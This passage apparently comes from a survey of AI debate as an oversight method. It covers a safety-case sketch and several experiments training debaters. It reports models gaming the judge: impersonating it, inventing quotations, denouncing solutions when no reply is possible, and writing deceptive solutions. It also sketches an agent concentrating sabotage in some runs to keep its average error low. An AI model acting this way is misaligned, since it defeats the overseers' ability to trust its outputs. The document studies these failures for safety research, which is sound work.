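| 1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Suitable models of limited size exist | Training has levelled off, and did so at this equilibrium and not at a worse one |
| 2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | Debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure *M* | *M* is usually right, even with slightly wrong inputs |
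| 3. The error rate stays low during deployment | Bounds on the total loss, if training continues | The developer has set up the continued training correctly |
| 4. With this error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm | The number of bad actions to expect | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs can't coordinate |

Most of the difficulty is in the right-hand column. The evidence that training can find the equilibrium is that a computer can quickly solve games small enough to write out in a table, but the sketch says debate is not such a game. It leaves blank the evidence for two other claims: that exploration hacking is the main obstacle, which it calls "mostly a hunch", and that small errors in the inputs to *M* don't change *M*'s answers.

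The sketch predates prover–estimator debate. The corrected 2026 theorem now provides much of what the middle column requires for claims 1 and 2, under its own stability and provability conditions, but it provides nothing in the right-hand column.

The sketch relies on continued training to handle generalization. Debates evaluate everything the agent does in deployment, and the developer regularly updates the agent. If new kinds of questions change its behavior, further training on the same reward corrects it.

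How well this works depends on the reward. With a perfect reward, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows only as the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions cause ten times the loss. If the reward misses a fixed share of bad actions, the loss from those actions grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Over a long deployment, most of the harm would therefore come from errors that debate can't detect.

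As an additional check, a version of the model trained for this purpose debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. This catches more of the random errors, but not errors that the judges share.

The fourth claim also depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of them bad on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is below one in a million. But an agent that chooses when to misbehave could take 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. Its average would still be 1%, and it would sabotage a third of the research. Resetting the datacentre keeps runs from building on one another, but it doesn't stop errors from bunching within a run. The calculation the sketch proposes uses a probability distribution over the error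 rate, which would have to account for such an agent.

None of this works when a single mistake can be disastrous, because continued training corrects the model only after it has acted. The sketch suggests debating candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader objection, that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify finished systems at deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which makes continued training part of its argument and serves mainly to identify missing research. The sketch itself concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

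### Experiments that train debaters

Only experiments can show what training on a debate game produces. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, all using much simpler games than those in the theorems.

The largest experiment is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August. The questions were hard competition-style mathematics problems, and the researchers used the known answers only for measurement. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. It voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

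In the comparison group, the judge read Alice's solution without any criticism. Alice soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it or an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

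With Bob's criticism, she reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% without it. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is based on four training runs with debate and three without. The researchers calculate a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

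Accuracy stayed near its peak under debate. This result is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so can't stop training at the right moment. Debate made training slower and required a good deal of adjustment, including the word limits that kept Bob from overwhelming the judge.

Bob wasn't honest in the way the theorems require. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded when Alice lost. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also complained about harmless ambiguities in the wording of the problem. The judge could usually tell the valid objections from the harmless ones, so having Bob as a critic was still much better than having no critic.

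This changed when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Bob then often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate again. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals with fixed debaters, so replies may help mainly when a weak judge faces a critic that learned to bluff during training.

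In preliminary tests, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. This fits the idea that a fixed critic is one more thing for Alice to exploit.

In the same experiment, when the researchers trained on the answer key, rewards were much higher on the training problems than on new ones. When a judge gave the rewards, the gap was much smaller. The researchers' explanation is that mathematical skills are often specific to a type of problem, while a trick that fools the judge may work on all of them. So a developer who sees similar rewards on old and new problems can't conclude that honest behavior has carried over, because the tricks may have carried over instead.

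Arcadia Alignment approximated training by generating up to 20 solutions to a programming question and keeping the one that did best. Selecting for the judge's approval alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Optimising the critic as well brought only small, statistically insignificant gains. The experiment used only 10 questions. Choosing among 20 attempts also reveals little about rare strategies. A strategy that the model uses once in a thousand attempts has a 2% chance of appearing among the 20, whereas real training could gradually make it common.

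### When the critic hacks the judge

*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar experiment that went less well. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems were easier. The published curves come from a single random seed.

In one version, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. It learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate because it rejected so many correct solutions. A stronger judge also came to reject correct solutions, but more slowly and less often.

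Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and it ended up between the results of training with the judge alone and training on the answer key. A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still give the proposer an incentive to answer correctly. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Completeness, in the sense of the theorems, fails, but the proposer is still four times as likely to win with a correct solution as with a wrong one.

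Developers who only want good proposals might accept this, but relying on it seems risky because the incentive disappears if the critic learns to make the judge reject everything. The researchers blame the rules, which never reward the critic for admitting that a solution is correct and give it the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

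The Google DeepMind group thinks the easier problems explain some of the difference between the two experiments, because the models could already solve and judge most of them before training. But its critic also dominated when it had no word limit, and the group expects debate training to produce judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October, still lists judge exploitation as an open challenge.

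Guan and Hou tried to train models in prover–estimator debate and found no clear improvement. They also ran debates without updating either model. The estimator's scores swung widely there too, so swings during training don't necessarily mean that the models were learning. Some scores looked perfect because the estimator had failed to state a valid probability and the software had nothing to score.

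### Training the verifier as well

In all of these debates except Guan and Hou's, the judge stays fixed while the debaters learn to persuade it. *Prover–verifier games* train the verifier too. Training the verifier can remove weaknesses a prover has found, but it usually requires correct answers for the verifier to learn from, which developers won't have for the hardest questions.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates finding an answer from explaining it. A fixed *solver* model produces solutions, and *translators* with different roles rewrite them for a verifier. Training alternates between the translators, which learn to earn high scores from the verifier in their assigned roles, and the verifier, which learns to predict correctness. The translators and the verifier train on separate halves of the problems.

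Each round starts again from the original translator and verifier models, so a verifier's weights don't carry over what it learned about earlier tricks. Its training data has to include those tricks to keep it from forgetting them.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) compares several ways for a limited verifier to learn to question one or more powerful provers, all of them neural networks. It tests these methods on deciding whether two networks of points are the same up to relabelling, which is the problem in the story of Arthur and Merlin, and on checking code with language models.

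The approach goes back to Anil, Zhang and colleagues' *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Their prover tried to persuade the verifier of a particular answer, correct or not, and the verifier tried to answer correctly. They found that the order of play matters, because only some versions of the game have the right equilibria. On two small algorithmic tasks, the verifier learned to get reliable information from a prover it couldn't trust.

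Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to language models solving school mathematics problems. A "helpful" prover wrote correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" one wrote wrong solutions designed to fool it. Over training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. The same training also made the sneaky prover better at misleading people, who became worse at catching its errors.

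Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early success for debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained models to win debates about reading-comprehension questions, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the training signal didn't use correct answers. Training consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. The experiment shows that training can make debates more informative for the judge. But the rules assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half of the time, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model that can choose its own answer learns to choose the true one.
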